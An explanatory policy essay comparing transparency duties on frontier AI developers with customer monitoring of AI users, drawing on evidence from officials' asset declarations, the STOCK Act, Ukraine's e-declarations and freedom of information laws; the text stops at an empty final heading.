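# Disclosure duties for frontier AI developers compared with monitoring of ordinary users

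## The two kinds of duty and the argument for treating them differently

A few companies train the most capable AI models, and a very large number of people use them. Governments that fear these models could cause severe harm, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon or break into critical networks, lack much of the information they would need to prevent it. They can get that information by law in two ways. One is to require the companies to report how they test their models, what has gone wrong, and how they responded. The other is to require businesses to find out who is using the models, or renting the computers that train and run them, and to watch for suspicious behaviour.

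A disclosure duty is a legal duty to reveal information about one's own conduct. For example, California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires AI companies to publish their safety rules and report serious incidents. The information may go to the public or only to a regulator. A customer check, or know-your-customer (KYC) rule, requires a company to establish who its customers are and, often, to report suspicious ones. Banks have long checked account holders to catch money laundering, and in 2023 the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed similar checks on customers who rent very large amounts of computing power.

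A disclosure duty requires a company to report facts about itself, while a customer check requires it to report facts about other people. A company knows the facts about itself better than anyone, but it also has the strongest reason to distort them. A bank has less reason to lie about a customer than about its own losses, but it may know little about the customer. It also bears only a small part of the harm from a false positive, an innocent person or transaction that it flags as suspicious.

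These definitions don't tie disclosure to the powerful or checks to ordinary people. Filing a tax return is a disclosure duty that most adults have, as the legal scholar Eric Orts points out in The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure*. And a check that applied only to customers renting enough computing power to train a leading model would mostly identify large companies. Placing the heavier duty of openness on whoever has more power is a further choice. It is based on the principle of asymmetric transparency, which is that duties to be open should grow with power while private individuals keep their privacy.

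### The parties

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts repeatedly until the model performs well. The best-known families are OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The generality of these models makes them hard to regulate. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Jeremy Howard, 2023) compares such models to computers and pens, which no manufacturer can guarantee against harmful use. Lawmakers usually define the frontier by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because they can count it, although it is only a proxy for what the model can do.

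A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general models. Each law defines the category differently, usually by training compute and revenue. The developer picks the data, runs the tests, sees the failures and decides when to release the model. It can also use the model internally for months before anyone outside knows it exists. Outsiders can examine the product on sale, but only the company knows about the test results, security breaches and internal use that disclosure duties are meant to cover.

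A cloud provider owns data centres and rents out the computers in them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest. Their customers range from a student who rents one chip for an evening to a frontier developer that rents tens of thousands for months. The provider knows who pays, how many chips the customer rents and for how long, but not necessarily what the customer computes on them. Some companies, including Google, are both cloud providers and frontier developers.

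A model user is a person or business that uses a model, typically through a chat window or by connecting software to the developer's servers. Such users send requests and receive answers without having access to the weights. The developer can log both the requests and the answers and can refuse service, which makes customer checks possible. These checks no longer work once a developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then download the model and run it on their own machine, where the developer can't see how it is used.

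### Openness for the powerful, privacy for everyone else

The cypherpunks, activists who have promoted strong cryptography since the 1980s as a route to political change, state the asymmetric principle most briefly: "Privacy for the weak, transparency for the powerful." The phrase is a chapter title in *Cypherpunks* (2012), which Julian Assange put together with fellow activists. Civil-liberties lawyers hold a milder form of the principle, as a presumption. Dorf on Law's *The Bush/Obama Privacy Doctrine* (2013) says that individuals' lives are private unless there is a good justification for snooping.

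Glenn Greenwald, the journalist who reported Edward Snowden's leaks about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency, gave the maxim its best-known wording. In a June 2013 Guardian column, which Common Dreams republished as *On Whistleblowers and Government Threats of Investigation* (2013), he wrote that citizens should know virtually everything about what officials do, which is "why they're called public servants." Officials should know virtually nothing about citizens, which is why citizens are called "private individuals". He complained that the US government had reversed this. A later version, listed first in Goodreads' *No Place to Hide Quotes*, reserves transparency for people who "carry out public duties and exercise public power".

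Greenwald's maxim does not clearly cover AI companies, because a frontier developer is a private firm that holds no public office, and its managers could call themselves private individuals. The maxim applies to them only if power rather than office creates the duty, as the security technologist Bruce Schneier argues. In *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, Schneier (2008) holds that nobody can judge a disclosure without knowing the relative power of the two sides. A police officer who sees a driver's identity card can search databases, open a file and put the driver's name on a watch list, while a driver who sees the officer's card can do next to nothing with it. Schneier suggests treating existing power as an exponent on the value of new information. With made-up numbers, two units of information are worth 2 to a party whose power is 1 and 8 to a party whose power is 3, so an even exchange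 widens the gap. He concludes that forced openness is generally good in government and generally bad in laypeople. He was writing about the state, but his reasoning also applies to any organisation that knows far more about people than they know about it.

Schneier was criticising the novelist and scientist David Brin, whose book *The Transparent Society* (1998) defends openness in both directions. In Arnold Kling's summary of the book for Econlib, Brin thinks that liberty depends more on the state being accountable than on it being weak, and that citizens can hold the powerful to account only if they can see them. Greenwald agrees with Brin on this, but they disagree about whether the weak can stay hidden. On his transparency page, Brin dismisses the hope of concealing information from elites as ignorant of history, and urges people to look back at them. His reply to Schneier, *In Defense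 of a Transparent Society*, uses a restaurant as the model. Diners rarely stare or eavesdrop, because other diners would catch them. If paper screens separated the tables, snoops could press an ear to the paper unseen.

The one-way principle also has to answer Brin's question of who decides which people count as a dangerous elite. He expects elites to write the definition and then exploit every exception in it. He adds that citizens can increase their own power by pooling their influence in campaign groups. Both men argue from examples, without data on how often exposure from below restrains anyone. But Brin's question has practical importance for AI law, because a threshold in training compute or revenue defines who counts as powerful, and the companies near the threshold have the most reason to lobby over where it is set.

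Howard reaches the asymmetry from a different concern, the concentration of power in the AI industry. He was responding to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 white paper that proposed safety standards for frontier models and possibly licences to build or release them. He argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model is safe, so a regulator who insists on a guarantee must limit the public to a narrow service instead of the model itself. In his view, the staff of a few companies would still have full access, and so far more power than everyone else, including governments. Others would try to gain the same power through theft, bribery or training their own model, for the roughly $100 million he thought GPT-4 might have cost to train. Stopping them would require surveillance of personal computers too, because gaming chips can also train models and volunteers could pool them over the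 internet.

Howard would regulate uses instead, through liability and disclosure. He would require anyone who connects an AI system to sensitive infrastructure to disclose it, and would have models carry information on how developers built them, much as food carries nutrition labels. His argument counts against licensing and surveillance but barely affects disclosure duties on developers, because a duty to report denies nobody access to a model. His premise that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it, is weaker now. Developers now run models inside their own companies before release, as agents that carry out long tasks on real computers. A rule that applies only to outside users does not cover that period.

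### The case for watching individuals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the strongest argument on the other side in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no authority can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output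 that lasts over a decade.

Bostrom's central example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Most people would not do so, and the threat of punishment would deter many of the rest. But Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an "apocalyptic residual" who would cause mass destruction even if they would suffer badly for it. In a world of eight billion, that is over 8,000 people. Threats would not stop them, and arresting them after an attack would be too late to save the city. The state would therefore have to watch everybody closely enough to stop an attack while someone is still preparing it. Bostrom imagines a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones worn around every neck, software that classifies what the wearer is doing, and officers who review suspicious cases. He estimates that this would cost about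 $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. Because the system would take years to build, a state that waits until the danger is plain may not have it ready in time.

Bostrom does not recommend mass surveillance outright. He lists its dangers, including despots who become impossible to remove and people who grow guarded and conventional because everything is on the record, but does not judge whether the benefits outweigh them. He told the student newspaper Cherwell that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

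Two parts of Bostrom's paper are more relevant to AI than the necklace. The first is a list of partial measures, such as background checks for staff in some biological laboratories and DNA synthesis sold only as a service by a few closely monitored providers. Customer checks on cloud computing or model access are similar, because they rely on a few gatekeepers and don't require cameras in people's homes. The second is that Bostrom limits his argument for universal surveillance to dangers that any individual could unleash. Where the danger comes from the incentives of a few powerful states, he thinks stronger domestic surveillance could just as easily make things worse. The case for monitoring users therefore depends on the empirical question of how much more destruction an ordinary person could cause with a model than without one. If the difference is small, the argument gives no reason to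 monitor ordinary users.

### Whether disclosure works at all

The asymmetric principle is worth little as policy if disclosure does nothing. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), the American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider searched the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois, found several hundred disclosure mandates, and surveyed the research on whether such mandates help people decide. They concluded that mandates regularly fail, and that failure is built into the method because success requires a long series of unlikely achievements by lawmakers, disclosers and readers. They also argued that, beyond the burden of paperwork, a mandate can drive out better regulation.

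*The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (The Regulatory Review, 2015) separates two obstacles to effective disclosure, overload (too much information in one document) and accumulation (too many documents). A US agency designed a much clearer mortgage form that tested well in experiments, but a borrower at a real closing receives at least 50 forms, often totaling over a hundred pages. Each lawmaker's required disclosures compete for the same limited attention, and no lawmaker has the authority to reduce the total.

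Ben-Shahar and Schneider write about standard notices to laypeople facing unfamiliar choices, such as borrowers, patients and suspects under arrest. Orts objects in The Regulatory Review that they stretch their conclusion too far. He names securities filings and greenhouse gas reporting as mandates that seem to work, though he offers them more as plausible cases than as measured ones. A frontier developer's report to a regulator is read by a few experts, so overload and the accumulation of notices should be less of a problem. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also argue that expert intermediaries, where they exist, can do without mandates, but this is hard to accept for facts that only the discloser holds. Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004) observe in *The Political Economy of Transparency* that journalists and consumer groups can investigate but cannot compel anyone to disclose. The political criticism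 of disclosure mandates does apply to AI. Companies would rather disclose than face other regulation, and a legislature may pass a disclosure law because it is the weakest option available.

### How disclosure could change conduct

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil studied eighteen disclosure policies, fifteen in the United States and three international, to find out why some work. They describe a cycle in which a law makes an organisation produce information, and people who read it change their views and act on them by buying elsewhere, suing, voting or protesting. The organisation notices and changes what it does. The cycle can fail at any step, and it can also run to completion without achieving the policy's aim. If food labels prompt shoppers to buy low-fat biscuits and eat twice as many, the policy changes behaviour but is not effective, because nobody's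 health improves.

Fung and colleagues' favourite example of successful disclosure is Los Angeles County, where restaurants have had to post an inspector's grade of A, B or C in the window since 1997. Early studies found that high-graded restaurants gained revenue, C-graded ones lost it, kitchens got cleaner and fewer people went to hospital with food-borne illness. Daniel Ho and colleagues disputed the health result in 2019, because the region had suffered a large salmonella outbreak just before grading began. Even so, the grades have what disclosure needs to work, since diners see them when choosing where to eat and can easily understand them. By contrast, Fung and colleagues report that the disclosure of medical errors in US hospitals had proved ineffective by 2004. Telling an error from bad luck took expert judgment, few people witnessed the errors, and patients still chose hospitals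 on the advice of doctors and family.

Four questions follow from the cycle, and they fit a customer check as well as a disclosure duty.

The first question is coverage, meaning who has to supply information, or about whom. Fung and colleagues found that this is almost always politically controversial. US toxic pollution reporting at first left out power plants and mines, and nutrition labelling left out restaurants, although Americans spend about half their food budget there. For a customer check, the gap to look for is displacement, where conduct moves to a provider or a form that the rule does not cover.

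The next question is whether anyone can check the information against evidence that the discloser does not control. US factories estimate their own toxic releases, and no one systematically audits the figures. Reported pollution has sometimes dropped suddenly because a company changed how it made its estimates. Customer checks face the same difficulty because customers can use forged papers and front companies.

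The two kinds of duty also differ in who reads the disclosures. Most disclosure laws name only "the public" as the audience, so the readers are whoever chooses to read. Where financial and pollution disclosure worked, intermediaries such as analysts and environmental groups did much of the reading. Reports about customers usually go only to an authority, so its capacity limits how many are read.

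The last consideration is what happens when the information shows something wrong, who has the power to act, and how often they use that power. For a customer check, this has to include what happens to people the check flags by mistake.

The last three questions fit into a simple condition. Fung and colleagues note that disclosers weigh the cost of failing to report accurately by the likelihood of getting caught. Splitting that likelihood in two makes it more useful. Let *d* be the chance that someone finds a false or missing statement, *a* the chance that someone able to act on the finding does so, *L* the loss that the discloser then suffers, and *G* the gain from the conduct it wants to hide. Disclosure deters only if

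*d* × *a* × *L* > *G*

Suppose the chance of discovery is 0.2, the chance of action is 0.3 and the loss is 1 million dollars. The expected loss is then 0.2 × 0.3 × 1,000,000 = 60,000 dollars, which gives a company reason to stop if it gains 50,000 dollars from the conduct, but not if it gains 100,000. To deter a gain of 10 million dollars at the same odds, the loss would have to exceed about 167 million. Because the terms are multiplied, the expected loss is zero if the regulator never acts, however large the fine.

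The condition also explains why disclosure suits companies better than it suits Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. A frontier developer can lose its revenue, its investors and its licence to operate. For a person who does not care about any loss, no value of *L* is high enough to deter them, and only interception helps. Most people who use AI models do not have a business at stake, but they do care about losses.

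This calculation leaves out three things. The first is reputation. Customers, staff and investors can leave without any action by an authority, so a company may behave well even where there is almost no chance of legal action. The second is conscience. Some people will not sign a false statement whatever they stand to gain, and some change course once a law makes them gather the facts, as manufacturers could when they had to add up their toxic releases, often for the first time. The third is the selection effect, a change in who takes or keeps a position because of a rule. Even if a disclosure duty changed no individual's behaviour, it might improve the average if the people with most to hide quit, or lower it if honest people who dislike exposure stayed away.

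## Public declarations of wealth by officials

An asset declaration is a form on which an official lists what they own, owe and earn. It is probably the most common disclosure duty that governments impose on the people who run them. The number of countries requiring one rose from 22 in 1980 to 161 by 2015. Some governments extended the duty to different politicians at different times, so researchers can compare politicians who had to declare with similar ones who did not yet have to. Few other disclosure duties on powerful people allow this comparison.

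### What officials file, and who checks it

In India, every candidate for state or national office must file an affidavit declaring their wealth before the election. Russia built one of the broadest disclosure systems in the world. In *New Research on the Effect of Income and Asset Disclosures*, David Szakonyi (2021) counts more than 2 million Russian officials who had to report each year. Both countries also require information about spouses and dependent children, since an official could otherwise avoid declaring a house by putting it in a spouse's name. Neither country's rules cover friends or adult children who support themselves.

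Officials' disclosure forms vary widely. For *Disclosure by Politicians*, Djankov, La Porta and colleagues (2010) collected the blank forms that members of parliament fill out in 106 countries and merged them into one imaginary form with 28 categories, running from homes and bank accounts to gifts, sponsored travel and unpaid directorships. They separate values, meaning how much something is worth, from sources, meaning what it is and where it came from. Values help a reader notice a politician who lives beyond their salary, and sources one who votes on a mining bill while holding mining shares. A Canadian MP gives the authorities the address and value of each property. The public gets a summary that omits the addresses and most of the amounts but names the MP's investments, sources of income and business connections.

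A registrar collects the forms, and in some countries a separate unit checks whether they are true. Djankov and colleagues scored these bodies from 0 to 1 on whether they are independent of parliament, publish their findings and are backed by penalties in law. The average country scored 0.32 for its registrar and 0.21 for its checking unit. In India, a false affidavit can lead to a fine, up to six months in prison or disqualification from office. However, *Financial disclosure and political selection* (Fisman, Schulz and Vig, 2019) mentions only a handful of exposed misstatements and one prosecution.

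### Public and confidential filing

Djankov and colleagues looked at the laws of 175 countries as of June 2008. The law required MPs to declare something in 109 of them and gave the public some kind of access in 63. The researchers tested this access by requesting the completed forms of the speaker and the first four members in alphabetical order. They got forms in 55 countries, four of which had only voluntary systems. They got none in 13 countries whose laws provided for public access. They did not try freedom of information requests, which they thought might have worked in seven of those 13.

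One cross-country study compared disclosure rules with scores on a corruption index from 0 to 6, where a higher score means less corruption. With national income and democracy held constant, countries where the public could read the forms scored about 0.3 points higher. Full publication of sources, compared with none, was associated with a score almost 0.8 points higher. Confidential filing was not associated with a better score. Countries that made MPs report more values to parliament had worse scores, as did countries with stronger checking units.

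That last result more likely arises because countries with serious corruption adopt strict rules in response than because checking declarations makes politicians more corrupt. The more welcome result about publication may also reflect reverse causation, since honest politicians lose little by opening their finances and may vote for openness more readily. Djankov and colleagues state that their correlations do not show cause. When they also controlled for press freedom and fuel exports, the link between published sources and the corruption index held only among the more democratic countries. The index measures experts' perceptions, and experts may give a government credit for publishing.

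### Who stands for office again

Fisman and colleagues found a better test in India, where a Supreme Court ruling made declarations compulsory from November 2003. Indian states vote about every five years, on different dates. Eleven states held elections in the 18 months before the rule began, and eleven in the 18 months after. By the next round, around 2008, politicians in the later group were declaring for the second time and those in the earlier group for the first. A second declaration shows how much richer a politician became while in office, which a single declaration cannot show.

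When the second declaration fell due, the share of sitting state legislators who stood for re-election dropped by about 13 percentage points, from a base of around 75 per cent. The first declaration had no such effect. Runners-up, who filed the same forms but had held no office in between, stood again as often as before. This pattern fits what voters seem to care about. When Simon Chauchard and colleagues described imaginary politicians to voters in the state of Bihar, the voters strongly disapproved of those who had grown rich in office but did not mind those who were rich to begin with.

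India redrew its constituency boundaries during the same period, which might also have persuaded some legislators to retire. Fisman and colleagues found nearly the same result in constituencies where the boundaries had barely changed. They also found that voters liked the remaining incumbents better after the disclosure rule. In contests where the previous winner and runner-up met again, incumbents went from being 5.7 percentage points less likely to win than their old rivals to 4.1 points more likely.

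Russia provides a second test under a much less democratic government. Its municipal councils have between 7 and 40 members, of whom only two or three work full time. Full-time councillors have had to file declarations since 2009, and part-timers have had to since 2015. *Indecent Disclosures* (Szakonyi 2022) uses 25,642 local elections to compare places that voted after the 2015 change with places that voted before it. In the places that voted after, about 25 per cent fewer incumbents sought re-election and about 10 per cent fewer candidates had suspicious financial histories.

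The 25 per cent is a relative figure. An earlier version, *Anti-Corruption Campaigns and Political Selection* (2018), put the fall at 6 to 7 percentage points, and the two figures are consistent if only about a quarter of part-time councillors stood again before the change. Russia toughened the penalties in the same year as it widened the coverage, but the earlier version helps separate the two effects. Full-time councillors faced the new penalties too, and their rate of standing again fell by a smaller amount that was hard to distinguish from chance. Declaring for the first time therefore seems to have driven most of the exits, although full-time councillors who strongly objected to declaring may have left years earlier.

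The results from the two countries differ on what happened next. Russian incumbents who stood again won about as often as before, so there is no sign that voters there thought the remaining councillors were better. The findings on the press also differ. Szakonyi found stronger effects in regions where journalists could work freely, while Fisman and colleagues found slightly weaker effects in Indian states with more newspaper readers, perhaps because voters there already knew a good deal about their politicians. The Indian result is only marginally significant, so it is weak evidence that declarations can work without journalists.

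### Whether officials behave differently in office

These are selection effects, so they do not show whether anyone who stayed in office took fewer bribes. Fisman and colleagues could not compare how fast legislators grew rich before and after the rule, because the rule itself created the data. Szakonyi had no measure of individual councillors' corruption over time. A politician's departure also does not prove that the rule prevented any theft, since someone could plan to serve one term, profit from it and leave before the second declaration. Fisman and colleagues think this was not the main pattern, because the share of legislators standing again recovered at the following election, but they call their evidence suggestive.

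The declarations show that Indian politicians kept getting richer in office even though the public could see their wealth. BloombergQuint's *Do Indian Voters Mind Their Representatives Getting Rich In Office?* gives an average rise of around 350 per cent in a state legislator's wealth over a five-year term, against 17 per cent for Indian households. That comparison exaggerates the financial reward of office, because people who run for office tend to own businesses and land, and a few extreme cases can pull up an average. In a 2014 paper, Fisman, Schulz and Vig compared winners with runners-up from the same constituency when both stood again at the next election. The winners' assets grew 3 to 5 percentage points a year faster, and most of the difference came from politicians who had become ministers. The Association for Democratic Reforms (ADR), whose lawsuit led to the Indian rule, cites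 a similar gap of 4 to 6 per cent from work by Rikhil Bhavnani.

*Private Returns to Bureaucratic Appointments* (Chaudhary and Yuan, 2021) matched the asset declarations of elite Indian civil servants on fixed salaries with their career histories. After a transfer to an important ministry, the annual growth rate of an official's declared assets was 10 per cent higher. These officials knew that their declarations would record the increase, so they either expected nobody to ask or had an explanation ready.

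### The STOCK Act

Members of Congress had been filing annual reports since the 1970s when a 2012 law made the rules stricter, so the United States is one of the few places where researchers can compare conduct before and after such a change. The law, the Stop Trading on Congressional Knowledge (STOCK) Act, confirmed that the ban on insider trading applies to members. It also requires them to report within 45 days any trade of more than $1,000 by themselves, their spouses or their dependent children. They report each amount only as a range, such as $1,001 to $15,000.

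The standard fee for a late report is $200, and the ethics committees can waive it. By early 2023 Business Insider had counted 78 members who had reported trades late or not at all. Knowingly filing a false report carries much heavier penalties, but prosecutors have to prove intent, and they have not convicted any member of insider trading under the Act. The best-known investigation concerned Senator Richard Burr, who sold a large amount of stock in February 2020, shortly before the market crashed because of the pandemic. The Justice Department closed the investigation without charges.

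Under the deterrence condition in the previous section, a $200 loss would deter only someone who stood to gain less than $200 by keeping a trade quiet, even if discovery and action were both certain. Any further deterrence has to come from embarrassment. This has some effect because newspapers and websites now follow the reports closely, but a member in a safe seat can tolerate it.

It is hard to say whether the Act changed how members trade, because studies disagree about how well they traded before it. Alan Ziobrowski and colleagues found in 2004 that senators' purchases in the mid-1990s had beaten the market by about 0.85 percentage points a month. Andrew Eggers and Jens Hainmueller found that members' portfolios did 2 to 3 per cent a year worse than the market from 2004 to 2008. William Belmont and colleagues found no sign of superior stock-picking between 2012 and 2020. If the advantage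 had already gone by 2008, the Act cannot have removed it. Averages may also hide high returns among a few well-placed members. Shang-Jin Wei and Yifan Zhou reported in 2025 that members who rose to leadership positions later outperformed comparable colleagues by as much as 47 percentage points a year.

Congress has also narrowed the Act. The original version would have put the declarations of senior officials and congressional staff online in a searchable public database. In April 2013, before most of that had taken effect, both chambers voted without debate to repeal the online requirement for everyone except the president, the vice-president, members of Congress, candidates for those offices and the most senior appointees. The stated reason, which an official review had supported, was a risk to national security and staff safety. Congress also dropped the searchable database, which is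 harder to explain on security grounds for members whose reports were going online anyway.

Dissatisfaction with disclosure has led to proposals to ban the trading itself. In July 2026 the House passed the Stop Insider Trading Act by 232 votes to 198. The bill would stop members, their spouses and their dependent children from buying publicly traded stocks, as CBS News reported in *House passes bill to limit stock purchases by members of Congress* (2026). Democrats objected to the bill's exclusion of the executive branch and to its unrelated provision on voter identification, according to ABC News' *House passes bill that would ban members from buying stock* (2026). The bill failed its first procedural vote in the Senate on 30 September, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers' stock trading bill falls short in Senate* (2026).

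Republicans have since introduced another version of the stock trading ban, which would let members of Congress keep the stocks they already own. *Congressional Stock Trading Ban Is Back* (Griffiths, 2026) reports criticism of it from both parties. In early December 2026, members could still trade shares in companies they regulate, provided they reported the trades.

### Ukraine's electronic declarations

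Ukraine went further than the United States in both publication and punishment. In September 2016, under pressure from campaigners and foreign lenders, it opened an online register in which anyone could look up an official by name. About 100,000 senior officials filed by the first deadline at the end of October. Many earned modest public salaries but listed large sums in cash and collections of watches and paintings. Some probably overstated their cash, since an official who declared a million dollars in banknotes could later spend that much without explaining where it came from. A new agency, the National Agency on Corruption Prevention, was responsible for checking the forms. A large enough false entry was a crime with a sentence of up to two years.

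In October 2020 the Constitutional Court struck down the criminal offence and most of the agency's powers to check and publish declarations. Forty-seven members of parliament had brought the case. They and the judges all had to file declarations themselves, and the agency had reported apparent omissions in some of the judges' declarations. The court's argument had some merit, because an executive agency that can investigate judges can also put pressure on them. That was a reason to find a different way of checking judges, but the court removed the offence for everyone, and investigators had to drop dozens of open cases. Parliament restored the offence in December without a prison term, which it reinstated in 2021.

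After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine's government closed the register to the public and parliament suspended the duty to file. Both steps were easy to defend while Russian forces were occupying towns and looking for local officials. In September 2023 parliament voted to restore filing but keep the register closed for another year. A petition asking President Volodymyr Zelensky to veto the bill gathered more than 80,000 signatures within days, and he sent the bill back. Parliament then passed a version with an open register, and public access returned in December 2023, with exceptions for people such as serving soldiers.

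People who had to file declarations weakened the duty at almost every stage, usually for partly reasonable reasons. Voters, the president and lenders restored it in 2023, after the International Monetary Fund had made the return of declarations a condition of its support. Russia had no comparable pressure to preserve the duty. In December 2022 President Vladimir Putin suspended publication of officials' declarations for the duration of the war, so local journalists lost the material for the reporting that had given the law much of its force.

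### Honest candidates and hidden assets

The main objection to asset declarations is that they keep honest people with ordinary reasons for privacy out of politics without deterring dishonest people, who can put their money in a relative's name. Publishing a politician's wealth can also attract hostile press coverage, robbers or kidnappers. Courts have mostly rejected the privacy claim. A reply to readers under Szakonyi's article lists rulings in Germany, Romania, Chile and the United States that upheld declaration laws.

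Indian politicians did not start leaving at the first declaration, and runners-up did not leave along with winners. This is good evidence that privacy was not the main deterrent for people who had already run for office once. The Indian data don't cover people who never stood because of the form, and the Russian data are less reassuring about them. Szakonyi identified suspicious financial histories mainly by occupation, treating small entrepreneurs who deal in cash as likely tax evaders. Their share of candidates fell by less than one percentage point overall. Nearly all of the fall came from the regions with the most frequent tax audits, where it reached 1.7 points, as one would expect if tax evaders feared being caught. But honest shopkeepers might also prefer not to give the authorities a list of their assets, since by Szakonyi's count Russia had over 100,000 businesspeople in jail.

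Some politicians do hide assets when they declare their wealth. The Panama Papers, a 2016 leak from a law firm that set up offshore companies, exposed assets that Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, had left off his declarations. Szakonyi (2024), in *Corruption and Co-Optation in Autocracy*, found hidden wealth among roughly a quarter of the members of Russia's national parliament. Writing for a general audience, Fisman (2018) warned that politicians who get used to declarations "may simply grow more adept at hiding their wealth". Szakonyi argues, however, that hiding wealth takes money and trust, because a shell company needs a lawyer and a cousin who holds a house in his name can keep it. Registers of company ownership are meant to make hiding wealth even more expensive.

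India offers a rough test of what happens when wealth becomes harder to hide. In November 2016 the government cancelled all 500- and 1,000-rupee notes overnight, so people with hoards of cash had to take them to a bank, which left a record. Fisman and colleagues compared five states that had voted a few months before the change with five that voted a few months after it. The share of incumbents who stood again was about 12 percentage points lower in the later group, while runners-up again showed no change. Ten states is a small sample, and one of the later five, Uttar Pradesh, has more seats than the other four combined, so anything unusual about its 2017 election would strongly affect the result.

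The banknote episode suggests that the checks worth paying for are those an official cannot easily avoid. Many agencies compare declarations with public records such as vehicle and land registers. According to a different reply under Szakonyi's article, this is unlikely to catch much, since few crooked officials would register a car in their own name and then leave it off the form, so staff should look instead at how suspected officials live. Bank deposits and tax audits are also more useful than a register the official can avoid, because they record money the official would rather not mention.

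Whether officials are penalized depends on who has to impose the penalty. Indian prosecutors hardly ever acted on false affidavits, but voters could remove a legislator who had grown rich too quickly, and many legislators chose not to run again. In Russia, where voters had less power, the threat came from prosecutors, who brought hundreds of cases against municipal deputies, most of whom were aligned with the ruling party. Szakonyi suggests that the Kremlin allowed this because it had little to fear from local politicians. Most federal politicians also filed declarations but escaped any real scrutiny.

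## Freedom of information laws

Under a freedom of information law, anyone can ask a public body for records it already holds, such as emails, contracts or police video, and the body must hand them over unless an exemption applies. The public thus chooses what officials must reveal and when, whereas a declaration law fixes both in advance. *Electoral Incentives and Government Transparency* (Fisman, Malatinszky and Yegen, 2025) counts 119 countries with a freedom of information law. The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) dates from 1966 and covers federal agencies, while the states have their own versions.

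### From request to appeal

A requester describes the records in writing, and staff at the public body search for them. American federal agencies and British public bodies normally have 20 working days to reply. Before releasing anything, the staff remove exempt material. Exemptions cover areas such as national security, personal privacy, commercial secrets and internal deliberation. A requester who gets a refusal or no answer can appeal. In the United States, the appeal usually goes to the agency and then to a court. In the United Kingdom, it goes to the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator, and then to a tribunal.

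Selin and Butcher (2024) call disclosure under freedom of information laws "passive" transparency, because nothing is released until somebody asks, and argue that it has little effect without a strong administration to carry it out. The rules vary widely even within the United States. In 2024, eight states required an answer to most requests within three days, while twelve set no deadline. In one comparison, the average fee was $2 in Washington state and $431 in Idaho.

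An old email released under a freedom of information law is usually better evidence than an asset declaration, because officials write declarations for the people who will judge them, and the email's writer usually had no such reader in mind. But every politician fills in the same declaration form, so readers can compare the answers. People requesting records have to guess which ones exist, and the body under scrutiny does the searching. MuckRock, a website that files requests for its users, had sent 67,810 requests to US state and city bodies by September 2024. Fisman and colleagues found that agencies had completed 29,531 of them, rejected 6,058 and produced no matching records for another 15,395. Requesters can rarely check whether the no-records replies were honest, though many probably were.

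### Convictions after stronger state laws

The best evidence that these laws reduce wrongdoing comes from US states that replaced a weak law with a strong one. Twelve did so between 1987 (New Hampshire) and 2003 (Pennsylvania), according to CT by the Numbers' *Strong Freedom-of-Information Laws Reduce Government Corruption About 20 Percent, Study Finds* (2014). Cordis and Warren (2014), in *Sunshine as disinfectant*, found that the rate at which courts convicted state and local officials of corruption roughly doubled after a switch, then declined over time.

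A rise in convictions can mean more corruption or better detection, because

convictions = corrupt acts × chance that an act leads to a conviction

Suppose officials in a state commit 100 corrupt acts a year and 5 per cent lead to a conviction. A strong freedom of information law doubles that rate to 10 per cent, so convictions rise from 5 to 10 before officials adjust. Once officials notice the risk and commit 20 per cent fewer corrupt acts, convictions fall to 8, which is still more than before the law. Cordis and Warren infer that corruption drops by about 20 per cent. They think earlier researchers found little effect because those studies did not separate the drop in corruption from the higher chance of conviction.

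The conviction rate did not change for federal officials, whom the state laws do not cover, so a general crackdown by prosecutors is an unlikely explanation. The changes were larger in states with more intense media coverage and in states whose laws imposed strong liabilities on officials who broke them. The 20 per cent figure is less certain than the doubling, because nobody can count undetected bribes. Convictions would also fall from their peak if officials had become better at hiding what they did.

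Raymond Fisman, who co-wrote the Indian studies of asset declarations, and his colleagues later compared how different states treated identical requests that MuckRock users had sent to many agencies at once. Agencies rejected more requests in states with more corruption prosecutions, but rejection rates had essentially no correlation with the strictness of the state's law. If a strict law does not make agencies release more, it is unclear how it could double detection, as Cordis and Warren found. Both findings could hold if states with secretive agencies are the ones that pass strict laws, or if a new law makes agencies more open for some years before they return to their old habits. The MuckRock requests date from 2010 onwards, after all twelve switches.

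Studies comparing countries conflict more clearly. In 2010, the economists Escaleras, Lin and Register reported no clear link between information laws and corruption in developed countries, but an association with more corruption in developing ones. Costa found in 2013 that perceived corruption rose after countries passed a law. Vadlamannati and Cooray also found a rise at first, but a decline the longer a law had been in force, and better results where the press was free and parties competed for power. These studies rely on ratings of how corrupt a country seems. A law that exposes scandals can worsen the rating even if officials are no more corrupt than before, which is how Fisman and colleagues interpret Costa's result. Countries also do not adopt these laws at random. Daniel Berliner found that the laws pass more often where the governing party faces a strong opposition and may soon lose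 power and need access to the information.

In a narrower study that did not use the corruption ratings, Dan Honig and colleagues compared aid projects before and after donor agencies adopted access-to-information policies. Projects turned out better afterwards, but only at donors that let people appeal when a request was refused.

### A request compared with a bribe

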